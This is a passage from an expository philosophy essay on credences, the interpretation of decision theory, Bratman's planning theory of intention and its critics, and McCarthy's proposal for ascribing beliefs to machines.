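Richard Jeffrey avoided such acts in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by ranking propositions alone, according to how much she would welcome the news that they are true. His central idea is that if two propositions can't both be true, the news that one or the other is true is worth the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities:

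$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

Suppose she learns that she has won either the book (worth 2) or the radio (worth 5). If this news is worth 4 to her, she must think the radio twice as likely as the book, since $(2 \times 5 + 1 \times 2)/3 = 4$. Jeffrey's corresponding axiom requires only that the value of "the book or the radio" lie between the values of the book and the radio. His axioms are easier to accept than Savage's, but they don't guarantee that only one probability function will fit her preferences.

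### Do credences summarise choices or cause them?

The theorems leave open what it means to say that an agent's credence in rain is 0.7. Behaviourists treat the number as part of a convenient summary of her preferences, which they equate with what she chooses or would choose. Mentalists take it to describe a state of mind that helps to cause her choices. According to Okasha's *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2016), economists typically take the behaviourist view and philosophers the mentalist one.

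Behaviourism has a better case here than its reputation in psychology suggests. Thoma (2021) points out in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that people choose out of habit, on impulse or after long deliberation, and that researchers have also applied decision theory successfully to rats, pigeons and monkeys. A theory that doesn't specify the causes of choice can cover all of these cases if the choices are consistent. But it can't ignore the mind completely. If a woman declines a radio because she thinks the box is empty, her choice looks inconsistent until we describe her options as she sees them. Thoma accepts this, but thinks a behaviourist can allow it without treating preferences as mental states.

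Mentalists object that a summary of someone's choices can't explain those choices. If "her credence in rain was high" only describes the pattern of her choices, then saying that she took the umbrella because her credence was high means only that this choice fits the others. It doesn't identify what produced any of them. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the view that beliefs and preferences are as real as the unobservable things in physics, such as electrons. We don't treat "electron" as merely a redescription of instrument readings, and they argue that taking mental states equally seriously fits best scientific practice.

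Thoma replies that the attitudes in decision theory are not the ones we use to explain what people do. We say that someone drank from the mug because she wanted coffee. A decision-theoretic model needs a much more detailed preference, such as one for drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. It isn't plausible that she had a preference about every such combination before she reached for the mug. Thoma concludes that the model can help us discover the simpler desires behind her choices, but does not describe them. Thoma also extends the argument to probabilities, where it seems weaker, because "it will rain" is no more detailed in the model than in ordinary conversation.

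Okasha recommends the mentalist reading for describing how people decide, but argues that we need the behaviourist one for saying how they should. The behaviourist reading is attractive here because advice to have consistent preferences makes sense whatever produces them. But Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that if having credences and utilities just means fitting the theorem, then anyone who has them already maximises expected utility, and there is no point in telling them to do so. A behaviourist can reply that the real advice is to obey the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg answer that the theorem then adds nothing, because the argument started from the axioms. This objection matters if the theorem was supposed to justify maximising expected utility, but a behaviourist who only wants a compact way to check whether choices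 are consistent can accept it.

### People who break the axioms

Real people's preferences often don't satisfy the axioms in the first place. Meacham and Weisberg cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that used versions of a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, someone draws a ticket at random from a hundred, and each option pays the amounts shown:

| | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 |
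|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 0 | 2,400 |
| B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| C | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

Most people choose B over A, because B is certain to pay. Most also choose C over D, because C pays more and has almost the same chance of paying. The two choices differ only in the last column, which is the same for both options within each choice, so by the independence axiom it should make no difference. No utility function fits both preferences. If we set the utility of winning nothing at 0, preferring B to A requires $0.34\,u(2400)$ to be greater than $0.33\,u(2500)$, and preferring C to D requires it to be smaller.

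People also seem to violate transitivity. In experiments on preference reversal, they choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they turned down. Meacham and Weisberg add everyday examples. Many of us would drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. If we adjust the utilities every time someone does something odd, for instance by saying that these shoppers get a special thrill from a large percentage discount, then "utility" just means whatever makes the theory fit the choice.

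Meacham and Weisberg think that even if someone obeyed all the axioms, the theorem would show only that she could be *represented* as maximising expected utility. A cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller who never gets tired, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes wakes up after a blow to the head with Moriarty's credences and utilities but his own old preferences. He believes a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger and wants that to happen, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem assigns him his old credences, which he no longer has. A behaviourist will say that this story makes no sense, because there is nothing more to Holmes's credences than his preferences. For Meacham and Weisberg, that is an additional claim about the mind, which the theorem doesn't prove.

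A theorist could claim only that people approximately obey the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is interesting only if no other theory of the same kind does better, and they think several do, including Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of prospect theory. The theorist might then claim that the credences in the theorem are the ones we *would* have if our preferences obeyed the axioms. But nobody has studied people like that, and they might come to obey the axioms in many different ways.

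The remaining option is to define credences as the numbers in the theorem. This suits the formal-construct view best, since it makes no claim about inner states. Meacham and Weisberg judge the definition by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's standards for replacing a vague concept, which require the replacement to be simple, precise, fruitful and similar to the original. They grant that this definition is simple and precise. But most people violate the axioms, so under this definition they have no credences, which makes it of little use for describing or advising them.

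Elliott has a good reply to part of this. Most theories that do better than expected utility add something to it, such as an attitude to risk, and keep the close connection between how strongly someone believes it will rain and how much she values a bet on rain. The experiments therefore show that the betting formula needs correcting, but they give no reason to stop using preferences to measure credences. Suppose a cautious woman whose credence in rain is 0.8 values the rain bet as if it were 0.7. The original formula gives 0.7, and a model that allows for her caution gives 0.8. A mentalist can say the second model is right. Someone who thinks a credence is only a term in a model has to explain why one model's number is her credence and the other's isn't, and can appeal only to how well each model does overall.

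Meacham and Weisberg also doubt that preference should be so central. Beliefs are also connected with fear, anger, memory and perception, and fear can stop a belief from having its usual effect on action. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. Elliott defends the role of preference by appealing to measurement, since something has to explain why a credence of 0.6 is stronger than a credence of 0.5, and by how much. The place of a bet between its two prizes in a person's preference ranking can explain this, and it is hard to see how fear or memory could.

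### The monk who prefers nothing

In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek describe a Zen monk looking at a mountain across a valley. He believes that it is Everest and that it isn't K2, but he is indifferent to everything, so there is no point in offering him bets. They argue that if such a monk is conceivable, any account that makes preferences part of what credences are is wrong. The betting formula doesn't work for him because he values the winning prize no more than the losing one, so applying the formula means dividing zero by zero.

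Elliott thinks a monk this indifferent is conceivable, though one might expect him to prefer an end to suffering to a kick in the shins. He also thinks it doesn't much matter whether the monk is conceivable, because many people who do want things have preferences that fit more than one set of credences, and only very demanding axioms rule this out. He adds that the monk is no counterexample to what Savage and Ramsey claimed. Savage's axioms require a preference between at least two outcomes, and Ramsey's imply one, so their theorems don't apply to the monk.

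It would still be better to have something to say about the monk, and Elliott suggests that we consider what he would prefer if his desires were different. Suppose there are two monks, Zee, whose credence that the mountain is Everest is 0.7, and Zed, whose credence is 0.6. Neither prefers anything to anything else, and learning more about the mountain wouldn't change that. Now suppose each came to value the six prizes as the woman does, while his credences stayed the same. Zee would be indifferent between the coin bet and a bet that paid the radio if the mountain was Everest. Zed would prefer the coin bet, because for him the Everest bet would be worth only $0.6 \times 5 = 3$. Elliott compares the monks to a robot with one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. To find out what a setting of the belief compartment meant, an engineer could keep that setting, change the desires, and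 watch what the robot did.

This makes preferences essential to credences and still allows for the monk, so Eriksson and Hájek's conclusion is too strong. But it works only if something in the monk could stay the same while his desires changed. The robot has its belief compartment, and a mentalist can suppose that the monk has some equivalent. If a credence is only a summary of someone's preferences, there is nothing to hold fixed, because Zee and Zed have the same preferences. The behaviourist seems forced to say that there is no fact about how confident either monk is. That is hard to believe about people who are looking at the mountain, although a behaviourist might reasonably accept one strange result about people who want nothing.

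### Belief as truth in a set of worlds

Logicians usually leave desires and bets out of it. Jaakko Hintikka, a Finnish philosopher, proposed in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) that a person believes something if it is true in every possible world compatible with what she believes. Written in symbols, agent $a$ believes $p$ in world $w$ just when $p$ is true in every world $v$ that $R_a$ links to $w$:

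$$w \models B_a\,p \quad \text{if and only if} \quad v \models p \ \text{ for every } v \text{ such that } w R_a v$$

Here $w R_a v$ means that $v$ is compatible with everything $a$ believes in $w$.

A simple model might have only two worlds, one rainy and one dry, with the dry one actual. A woman with the curtains closed has heard on the radio that it is raining, and she would have heard the same report in either world. She trusts it, so only the rainy world is compatible with what she believes. "It is raining" is true in that world, so she believes it, although it is false in the actual world. Her flatmate missed the report, but he has seen her put on her raincoat. Both worlds are compatible with what he believes, so he believes neither that it is raining nor that it is dry, though he does believe that it is one or the other. Since she thinks it is raining in both worlds, he also believes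 that she believes it is raining. The same rule covers his beliefs about the weather and his beliefs about her beliefs.

The rule would be circular as an explanation of what belief is, because it uses what the person believes to pick out the worlds. It is more useful as a description of how beliefs fit together. The model assigns the woman one set of worlds, and all her beliefs are true in every world in that set. She does not need a separate item in her head for each of "It is raining", "It isn't dry" and "It is raining or snowing", just as a map does not need a separate mark for every true sentence about the distances between towns.

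The rule also implies that people believe everything that follows from what they believe, which is obviously false of human beings.

### Knowledge that a designer ascribes

The formal model makes no claim about inner items, which is an advantage when the agent is a machine. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses studied systems of computers that exchange messages in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). Designers of these systems often reason informally about what each process "knows", for example that a process mustn't delete a file until it knows that another has a copy. Halpern and Moses defined this knowledge much as Hintikka did, taking the worlds to be the moments in every possible run of the system. A process knows something at a given moment if it is true at every moment, in every possible run, at which the process is in the same internal state.

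Suppose a rain sensor sends the message "rain" to a controller whenever rain begins, and sends nothing otherwise. The line sometimes loses messages but never alters or invents them. Once the sensor has sent the message, it is in the same state in runs where the message arrives and runs where the line loses it, so it doesn't know whether the message has arrived. If the message arrives, the controller enters a state it can reach only after rain has begun, so it knows that rain has begun. Neither device has to calculate any of this, and the controller's code may contain nothing about knowledge or possible runs. The designer ascribes the knowledge from outside to work out whether the system will do its job.

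The ascription isn't arbitrary, because the definition settles it once we have specified the possible runs. But it depends on the rest of the system as well as the controller. If an engineer replaces the line with one that sometimes delivers "rain" when nobody sent it, the controller can receive the message and be in the same internal state as before, yet not know that rain has begun.

Halpern and Moses used this definition to prove results that would be hard to see without it. In one example, two generals on opposite hills will win only if they attack at the same time, and they can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. One general sends "attack at dawn", and the other sends back a confirmation. But the second general doesn't know that the confirmation got through, so the first has to confirm the confirmation, and so on. Each successful delivery adds one more level of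 "he knows that I know", but no number of deliveries is enough for them to be sure of attacking together. Halpern and Moses proved that the generals need common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, and that no exchange of messages can produce it if delivery isn't guaranteed. The result applies equally to computers that have to act at the same moment, and it doesn't depend on what is inside them.

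Halpern and Moses define knowledge, which can't be false. A definition of belief has to allow for sets of worlds that leave out the actual one, as the woman's set did when she trusted the radio. Later logicians and computer scientists added desires and intentions to the same framework.

### Weighing eight pounds

Robert Matthews argues in *The Measure of Mind* (2007) that reports of belief work much like reports of weight. "The baby weighs eight pounds" mentions the number eight, but we don't think the baby weighs what it does because it stands in some relation to a number. "About 3.6 kilograms" uses a different number to describe the same weight. Similarly, "She believes that it will rain" mentions a proposition only to pick out a state she is in. Paul Churchland and Donald Davidson had earlier made similar comparisons.

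The theory of measurement explains why numbers can do this for weight. With a balance, we can find out which of two objects is heavier, and whether two objects together balance a third. If the results are orderly enough, we can assign numbers so that heavier objects get larger numbers and the number for two objects together is the sum of their separate numbers. Once we have chosen a unit, there is only one such assignment. This is a representation theorem too, and Savage's has the same structure, with preferences between acts in place of results on a balance. The theory also shows which features of the numbers are meaningful. An eight-pound baby is twice as heavy as a four-pound cat, but water at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as water at 10 degrees, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. People disagree about which features of credences are meaningful. Elliott assumes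 that it makes sense to say that someone believes one thing twice as strongly as another, while Lyle Zynda thinks that only the order is real.

Propositions would have to represent beliefs in a comparable way, with logical relations between propositions corresponding to relations between states of mind. "It will rain and be cold" entails "It will rain", and someone in the state we pick out with the longer sentence will usually act as people do when they expect rain, such as by bringing in the washing. If this is how belief reports work, we can't tell the state's internal structure from their grammar. Part of the appeal of Fodor's language of thought is that "believes that it will rain" looks like the description of a relation. On Matthews's view, the "that"-clause is no more evidence of an inner sentence than "eight pounds" is of an inner number. The brain may still contain sentences, but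 we would need other evidence to show it.

Belief can still be real under this comparison, just as the baby's weight is. A mentalist can say that the woman is in a real state that affects what she does, and that the proposition is only part of how we describe that state. But we know which relations between weights the numbers reflect, such as what happens when two objects are put on the same side of a balance, and nobody has given a similarly full list of the relations between states of mind that propositions are supposed to reflect. A woman who believes that it will rain can also say so, wonder whether it is true, and change her mind when she hears a better forecast, whereas the baby makes no use of the number that gives its weight.

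## Bratman's account of intention as commitment to a plan

Ada settled on the bus and Bea on the tram, although their credences and utilities were the same. Bratman's planning theory is an account of what settling adds to credences and utilities. After several papers in the early 1980s, Bratman (1987) developed the theory at length in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. The theory treats intentions as parts of plans, where a plan is a state that someone is in. A cook with a recipe has a list of steps, but has a plan to make the dish only after settling on making it.

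Bratman starts with intentions for the future, whereas Anscombe and many philosophers after her started with intentional action. It is easy to overlook what an intention contributes when someone is already acting, because a person who is starting her car would hardly say that she intends to start it. If she intends on Thursday to drive to the coast on Sunday, the intention can affect what she does in the three days before the drive.

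### The two views Bratman rejects

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman argues only indirectly against reducing intention to desire and belief. He describes what intentions do. If his description is plausible and ordinary desires and beliefs don't do the same things, there is less reason to expect the reduction to work. This doesn't refute the reduction, and philosophers still disagree about whether belief and desire alone could explain the same conduct.

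Bratman also rejects what he calls the Simple View, which holds that to do something intentionally, you must intend to do it. The view sounds obviously true, since a woman who starts her car intentionally surely intends something, and starting the car seems the natural candidate. It also treats intentions as states in their own right, as Bratman does. But if it were true, we could infer an intention from everything a person does intentionally, and Bratman thinks we would then attribute intentions that people don't have.

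### The video game

Bratman's counterexample begins with a skilled player guiding a missile towards a target in a video game. The game is difficult and she doubts she will succeed, but she hits the target in just the way she was trying to, so she hits it intentionally. Bratman then adds a second game. The player is ambidextrous and plays one game with each hand, hitting target 1 and missing target 2. She still hits target 1 intentionally. A defender of the Simple View can say that she intended to hit each target and that one of her intentions failed.

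Finally, suppose that the two games are linked and she knows it. There is a prize for hitting either target, but nobody can hit both, because the machines shut down if both missiles are about to strike. It may still make sense to play both games. If she has an independent 30 per cent chance with each missile, playing both raises her chance of the prize from 0.3 to $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, with a 0.09 chance of shutting the machines down. So she tries for both, and again she hits target 1.

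Bratman's argument then runs as follows:

1. She hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, she intends to hit target 1.
3. She is trying just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts. So if she intends to hit target 1, she also intends to hit target 2.
4. She knows that she can't hit both, and it is irrational to intend two things that you know you can't both do.
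5. She is not being irrational.

The Simple View is therefore false. Her missing target 2 doesn't affect the third premise, since people often fail to do what they intend.

The fourth premise relies on a requirement Bratman calls strong consistency. Someone's intentions are strongly consistent if she could carry them all out while all her beliefs were true. A plan to swim on Monday fails this test if she believes the pool is closed on Mondays, even if the plan conflicts with none of her others. Bratman's reason is practical. We form intentions largely to coordinate what we do, and a plan that can't succeed if our beliefs are true is no use for that.

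One could reply that the consistency requirement applies only to plans for the future, not to what the player intends while playing. Bratman points out that she may have planned her games that morning as part of her day, and those intentions must still fit with her other plans once she starts playing. We also don't let people hold inconsistent beliefs just because the beliefs are about the present. Another reply is that she has a good reason to be inconsistent, because she is more likely to win if she goes for both targets. But she only has to *try* to hit each one, and she can do that without intending to hit each one.

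A defender of the Simple View might also deny the first premise and say that she intentionally hits *one of the targets*. That would be right if she had fired a single gun at two targets close together, hoping to hit either. But in Bratman's case, she adjusts one hand in response to what she sees of target 1, and she stops when she sees that she has hit it. It seems too weak to say that she intentionally hit one or the other.

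Hugh McCann raised a more serious objection in 1991. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that Bratman ends up with too many states that resemble intentions. Bratman has to say that the player aims at target 1, and even acts "with the intention" of hitting it in one sense, but doesn't intend to hit it. An alternative is to say that she intends to hit both targets, and that good reasons can outweigh the requirement of strong consistency. Other philosophers suggest that she has two *partial* intentions, much as someone can have a credence of 0.5 in each of two incompatible propositions.

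Some evidence supports Bratman. People who notice that they intend two incompatible things usually change one of their plans. The player knows that she can't hit both targets and feels no need to change anything. If she did intend to hit both, she would be an exception to a regularity that helps us predict what people with intentions will do. A defender of partial intentions can say that the regularity holds only for full intentions, but would then be conceding that the player doesn't have the kind of intention Bratman describes.

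She may instead intend to try to hit each target, or to hit each one if she can. Bratman says that hitting target 1 is in the "motivational potential" of her intention, meaning that she can do it intentionally while carrying out the intention. He admits that the phrase is only a placeholder for an explanation, but he offers part of one. She hits the target intentionally if she wants to hit it, intends to try for that reason, and succeeds in the way she was trying to and through her own skill.

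### Filling in a plan

Bratman asks why we form intentions for the future instead of waiting until it is time to act. One reason is that thinking takes time, and we often have too little of it when we need to act. The other is that we need to coordinate with other people and with ourselves at other times. If he tells his wife that he is flying home to San Francisco on Sunday, she can arrange to meet him, and he can arrange the rest of his weekend around the flight.

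His decision to fly home on Sunday evening raises further questions, such as how to get from the hotel to the airport. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he has already planned to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the limousine. He could take a cab or a bus after seeing her. He again uses his desires and beliefs to choose between these, weighing the cab's speed against its cost. His earlier intentions determine which problem he is working on and which solutions he can consider, but not which of the remaining options is best.

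Two norms govern this kind of reasoning. One is strong consistency, which excludes the limousine. The other is means-end coherence: if you intend an end, and believe that you must now intend a certain means in order to achieve it, you should intend that means. The word "now" matters because most plans are partial. On Thursday he can rationally intend to fly home on Sunday without having decided how to get to the airport. If he still hasn't decided when the last bus is about to leave and there are no cabs, his plan is incoherent. (Logicians and computer scientists later built formal models of agents on these ideas.)

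Bratman thinks that treating an intention as just one more reason for doing what you intend makes intentions both too weak and too strong. It makes them too weak because someone who intends to fly home can't treat getting to the airport as merely one attractive idea among others. It makes them too strong because of what philosophers call bootstrapping. Suppose a man foolishly decides on an option worth 6 to him over one worth 7. If his decision gave him a further reason worth 2, the foolish option would now score 8, and he would be right to take it simply because he had decided on it.

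In 1987, Bratman instead defended the norms on the grounds that following them helps us get what we rationally want in the long run. But breaking them may sometimes serve us better. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the resulting dilemma. If the benefits of the general habit give us a reason to follow it on each occasion, bootstrapping returns. If they don't, we seem to have good reason to cultivate a habit that sometimes leads us to act irrationally.

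Bratman later said that means-end coherence forbids only the combination of intending an end, believing that a means is necessary, and not intending the means. The man can therefore satisfy the norm by giving up his foolish plan instead of carrying it out. Bratman also came to think that coherent plans are valuable both for what they help us to get and as part of governing our own lives. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, more radically, deny that there are any such special norms and hold that there are only reasons for acting in one way or another. An observer can predict behaviour without settling that dispute, because even if the norms are a myth, people usually fill in their plans and drop options that conflict with them.

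### The two bombers

The best-known example in the 1987 book is about two wartime pilots. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrorise the enemy population and weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory, knowing that the raid will kill the children in the school next to it. He has worried about this a great deal and concluded that destroying the factory is worth it. Both pilots expect to kill the children, but only Terror Bomber intends to, since their deaths are his means of weakening the enemy.

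Philosophers usually discuss such pairs in connection with the doctrine of double effect, according to which causing a harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even if causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. In a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman says he is mainly interested in the psychology behind the distinction rather than the moral principle.

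A less dramatic example shows the psychological difference. A woman intends to run a marathon and expects it to wear down her running shoes. She also intends to get to the track by nine. She works out how to get there on time, and her beliefs about where the track is guide her on the way. She doesn't look for ways to wear down her shoes, and she doesn't check during the race that they are wearing down. Her intentions also limit her other plans, so she can't agree to have breakfast across town at nine. We can turn these differences into three questions about the pilots.

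*Does he look for means to the effect?* Terror Bomber has to find out when the children will be in class and which bombs will destroy the building. Strategic Bomber has to answer similar questions about the factory, but he is not trying to work out how to kill the children.

Intending something involves screening out options that conflict with it. Suppose moving some troops would help the war effort but would also cause the enemy to evacuate the school before the raid. Terror Bomber can't agree to this unless he changes his plan. Strategic Bomber can, and he would probably be relieved by the evacuation.

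The two bombers differ in how they respond if the children in the school survive the bombing. Terror Bomber has a reason to turn round and try again, while Strategic Bomber will go home if the factory is in ruins.

On the last question, keeping track of an effect does not prove that an agent intends it, though failing to keep track of it is evidence that the agent doesn't. Bratman notes that a runner might watch the wear on her shoes to judge how far she has run, without intending to wear them down. Similarly, Strategic Bomber might use the damage to the school to judge whether he had hit the factory. The questions are also mostly about what a pilot *would* do, so if each raid goes exactly as planned, someone watching from the ground may not be able to answer any of them.

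Bratman doesn't deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally. If the running shoes were a family heirloom, and the runner noticed during the race that she was ruining them, we would probably say that she ruined them intentionally, although she never planned to. Bratman's explanation is that we use "intentionally" partly to say what people are responsible for, and we don't excuse someone from a harm he foresaw just because he didn't want it. We ask what someone *intends* to learn how he will reason and what he will do next. The Simple View conflates these two concerns. It implies that Strategic Bomber intends to kill the children, and anyone who relied on this would wrongly expect him to try again if they survived.

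Di Nucci shows in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* that the example leaves out a good deal. Bratman allows that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if that had been his only option. In that case the pilots need not differ in character at all, and the three questions reveal only the plans they actually have. Di Nucci also considers a version in which both pilots have the same goal, and both believe that killing the children and destroying the factory would each weaken the enemy. He asks what could make their intentions differ, and suggests that each pilot may simply have picked one option, as people do when they have no reason to prefer either. This is a difficulty for the claim that the doctrine of double effect explains why one pilot is worse than the other. It is much less of a problem for the planning theory, since Ada and Bea also formed different intentions from the same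 desires and beliefs.

### When to reconsider

An intention would be of little use if people kept reconsidering it. Bratman thinks Davidson's account overlooks the drawbacks of changing one's mind. Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given what one knows so far, and said there is generally no reason to act on it if one's view of the situation turns out to be wrong.

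Suppose a woman has decided to go to the theatre, and the evening is worth 10 to her. On the way she sees a poster for a string quartet playing nearby, which would be worth 10.5 to her. To reconsider, she would have to find out whether there are tickets, phone the friend she is meeting, and rearrange dinner. Suppose this effort reduces the value of her evening by 1. If she reconsiders and switches, she ends up with $10.5 - 1 = 9.5$, which is less than the 10 she gets by going to the theatre as planned. If the quartet were worth 12 to her, she would end up with 11, and reconsidering would be worthwhile.

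If she had known about both events from the start, she should have chosen the quartet. She would also choose it if she stopped to reconsider now, since she would already have spent the effort of reconsidering. It is still reasonable for her to go to the theatre, but only because she had already decided to. If she now learned that the theatre had burned down, she would have to reconsider, however much effort that took, because she can't rationally intend to do what she believes she can't do.

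She can't do this calculation every time she passes a poster, because the calculation is itself a way of reconsidering. Bratman says we mostly rely on habits. Suppose she comes across ten such alternatives over a year. Switching would gain her 0.5 in eight cases and 4 in the other two, before subtracting the 1 she loses each time she reconsiders.

| Habit | Gains | Costs | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
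| Never reconsider | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always reconsider | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Reconsider only the two large improvements | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Reconsider only one of them, and miss the other | 4 | 1 | 3 |

No habit works perfectly, so the last row is more realistic than the one above it. On the day she misses the other large improvement, she is 3 worse off than she could have been. Bratman would still call it reasonable for her to have kept her plan that day, provided her habit serves her well enough over time. He limits this defence to cases where she carries on without deliberating about whether to reconsider, because he wants to avoid what J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", sticking to a useful rule even when you can see that breaking it would be better. He conjectures that designers of artificial planning systems might do better without this limit.

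### Is an intention a kind of belief?

David Velleman and Kieran Setiya hold that an intention is a kind of belief about what one will do, a view called cognitivism about intention. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler defend a particularly strong version, on which intending to do something is simply believing that one will do it, on the basis of practical reasoning. The way people talk gives the view some support. Ada would normally express her intention by saying "I'm going to take the bus", which sounds like a statement of fact, and it would be odd for her to say "I intend to take the bus, but I may not take it."

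Cognitivism also offers a neat explanation of strong consistency. If Ada's intentions are beliefs, they have to be consistent with her other beliefs for the same reason any belief does, and we don't need Bratman's argument about coordination. Cognitivism explains means-end coherence less well. If Ada believes that she will take the bus, and that she can do so only if she buys a ticket, she should also believe that she will buy a ticket. But means-end coherence requires her to *intend* to buy one, and cognitivism doesn't obviously explain why an ordinary prediction that she will buy one isn't enough.

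Bratman's main reply is that people can intend things they don't believe they will do. He might plan to stop at a bookshop on his way home, knowing that he tends to go into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bicycle. He believes neither that he will remember nor that he will forget. Some cognitivists answer that he intends only to *try* to stop, but someone who is likely to forget the bookshop is also likely to forget to try. Setiya's better answer is that forming an intention makes people more confident that they will do what they intend, even if they aren't confident enough to believe it outright.

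We can't repair the view by saying that an intention requires only a belief that success is more likely than not. A man who gives himself a 0.6 chance of finishing a report today and an independent 0.6 chance of mending his bicycle has only a 0.36 chance of doing both. He could rationally intend each but be unable to intend both, and Bratman needs rational intentions to combine into larger plans.

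Another difficulty for cognitivists is explaining why Strategic Bomber's belief that he will kill the children isn't an intention, since he holds it as firmly as Terror Bomber does. Marušić and Schwenkler can say that it doesn't rest on practical reasoning in the right way. He decided to destroy the factory, and worked out from a map that the children would die. That seems correct, but it means that the same belief, held with the same confidence, can be an intention in one pilot and a mere prediction in the other. To predict whether a pilot will return to the school, we need to know which kind of belief he has.

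Velleman's early version explains more fully how such a belief could lead to action. He suggested that people want to understand themselves and therefore tend to do what they expect to do. Bratman objected that this desire would motivate us to fulfil all our expectations about ourselves, including the expectation of tripping over a step. Another worry is that on Thursday Ada has no more evidence that she will take the bus than that she will take the tram, so forming the belief that she will take the bus looks like wishful thinking. Velleman replies that she will have the evidence as soon as she has formed the belief, provided she knows that her intentions usually lead to action.

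Clark takes an intermediate position in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, arguing that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it, but that the belief is not part of the intention. The planning theory could accommodate this with few changes. Even if the cognitivists are right, Ada's belief that she will take the bus, unlike her belief that she will catch a cold this winter, has to lead her to look for a timetable and turn down conflicting invitations.

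### Planning as simulation

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, criticises Bratman from the perspective of reinforcement learning, a theory of how agents learn from the outcomes of their choices. An agent compares each outcome with what it expected and updates the value it gives to the action. In the model-based version, the agent also learns how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. It can then plan by simulating sequences of actions and calculating how well each sequence would turn out.

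Suppose a woman is choosing between a day at the coast and a day at the market. The coast is worth 10 to her if she catches the fast train and 4 if she takes the slow one, and the market is worth 8. If she has a 0.7 chance of catching the fast train, the coast has an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 4 = 8.2$, so she chooses it. If the chance falls to 0.5, the expected value falls to 7 and she chooses the market. She can't decide where to go without considering how she would get there.

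The abstract cites experiments in which people make one choice that affects which options they will have next. Their first choices depend on how likely and how rewarding each later option is, as they would if people were simulating what came next. The abstract concludes that planning *is* deliberation by simulation. On this view, intentions don't come before planning or stop deliberation, and people don't choose an end before they start thinking about means.

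This is a good objection to the idea that people settle on ends without considering how to achieve them. But Bratman doesn't need that idea, because his planning theory allows an intention to come after some planning and before the rest. The woman can think about trains before she decides on the coast. Her decision ends her deliberation about whether to go to the coast or the market, but she may still have to deliberate about what to pack and which train to catch, just as Bratman's traveller still had to choose between the cab and the bus.

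Bratman's point about limited resources also applies here. If the woman had five options at each of ten steps, she would have to simulate $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, sequences. The abstract suggests that people group small movements into larger units, which would shorten the search considerably. Even so, a friend who is coming too has to know on Thursday where they are going on Sunday, and can't make arrangements around a choice that she recalculates every hour.

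The experiments don't show whether people keep to their plans in this way, because a task with two choices gives them little opportunity to. A better test would offer people a slightly better option halfway through a longer task. An agent that could simulate everything again without effort would switch for any improvement, while Bratman's planner would often carry on with the original plan. A reinforcement-learning theorist could also predict this persistence by adding a penalty for each new simulation, but the model would then include a default of keeping to an earlier choice, which is much of what Bratman means by an intention.

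## Formal definitions of belief and intention for machines

A program that plans trips has to work out what a travel agent knows and what information an airline's booking computer can provide. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, concluded from cases like this that programmers would need accounts of belief and intention clear enough to build into software. These accounts would have to apply to machines as well as people, because the program would deal with both.

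### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) considers it legitimate to say that a machine believes something when the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought ascribing beliefs was most straightforward for machines whose workings we know, but most useful for machines whose workings we mostly don't know.

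Even someone who has a program's complete code may want to talk about its beliefs. In the 1970s, many people often shared one computer, with an operating system dividing its time among them. If a user complained that the system wouldn't run his program, one explanation might be that the system believed he didn't want to run it, had only just run it, or had used up his quota. An engineer could often test these possibilities while knowing little about the code. The code wouldn't show her the system's state at that moment, and a simulation might be a billion times too slow.

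McCarthy also discussed the Game of Life, twelve years before Dennett's *Real Patterns*. He imagined robots made of Life squares that know the rule and the starting position, so they could in principle calculate everything that happens. But each robot is part of the grid, and its simulation always runs more slowly than the grid. No shortcut could work for every configuration, because a robot could use it to predict its own next action and then do something else. McCarthy claimed, without proof, that a robot competing with the others would have to attribute beliefs and goals to them.

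McCarthy wrote $B(s,p)$ for "the machine believes $p$ when it is in state $s$". If we know how a particular machine works, we can say which states go with which beliefs. McCarthy doubted that any general rule could do this for all machines, so he gave criteria for judging a whole assignment of beliefs. Under a good assignment, the machine believes the obvious consequences of its beliefs, and its beliefs are fairly consistent and change for sensible reasons, such as new observations. The machine should also mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two assignments explain its behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better. A stone and Dennett's lectern don't change or do anything, so they get no beliefs.

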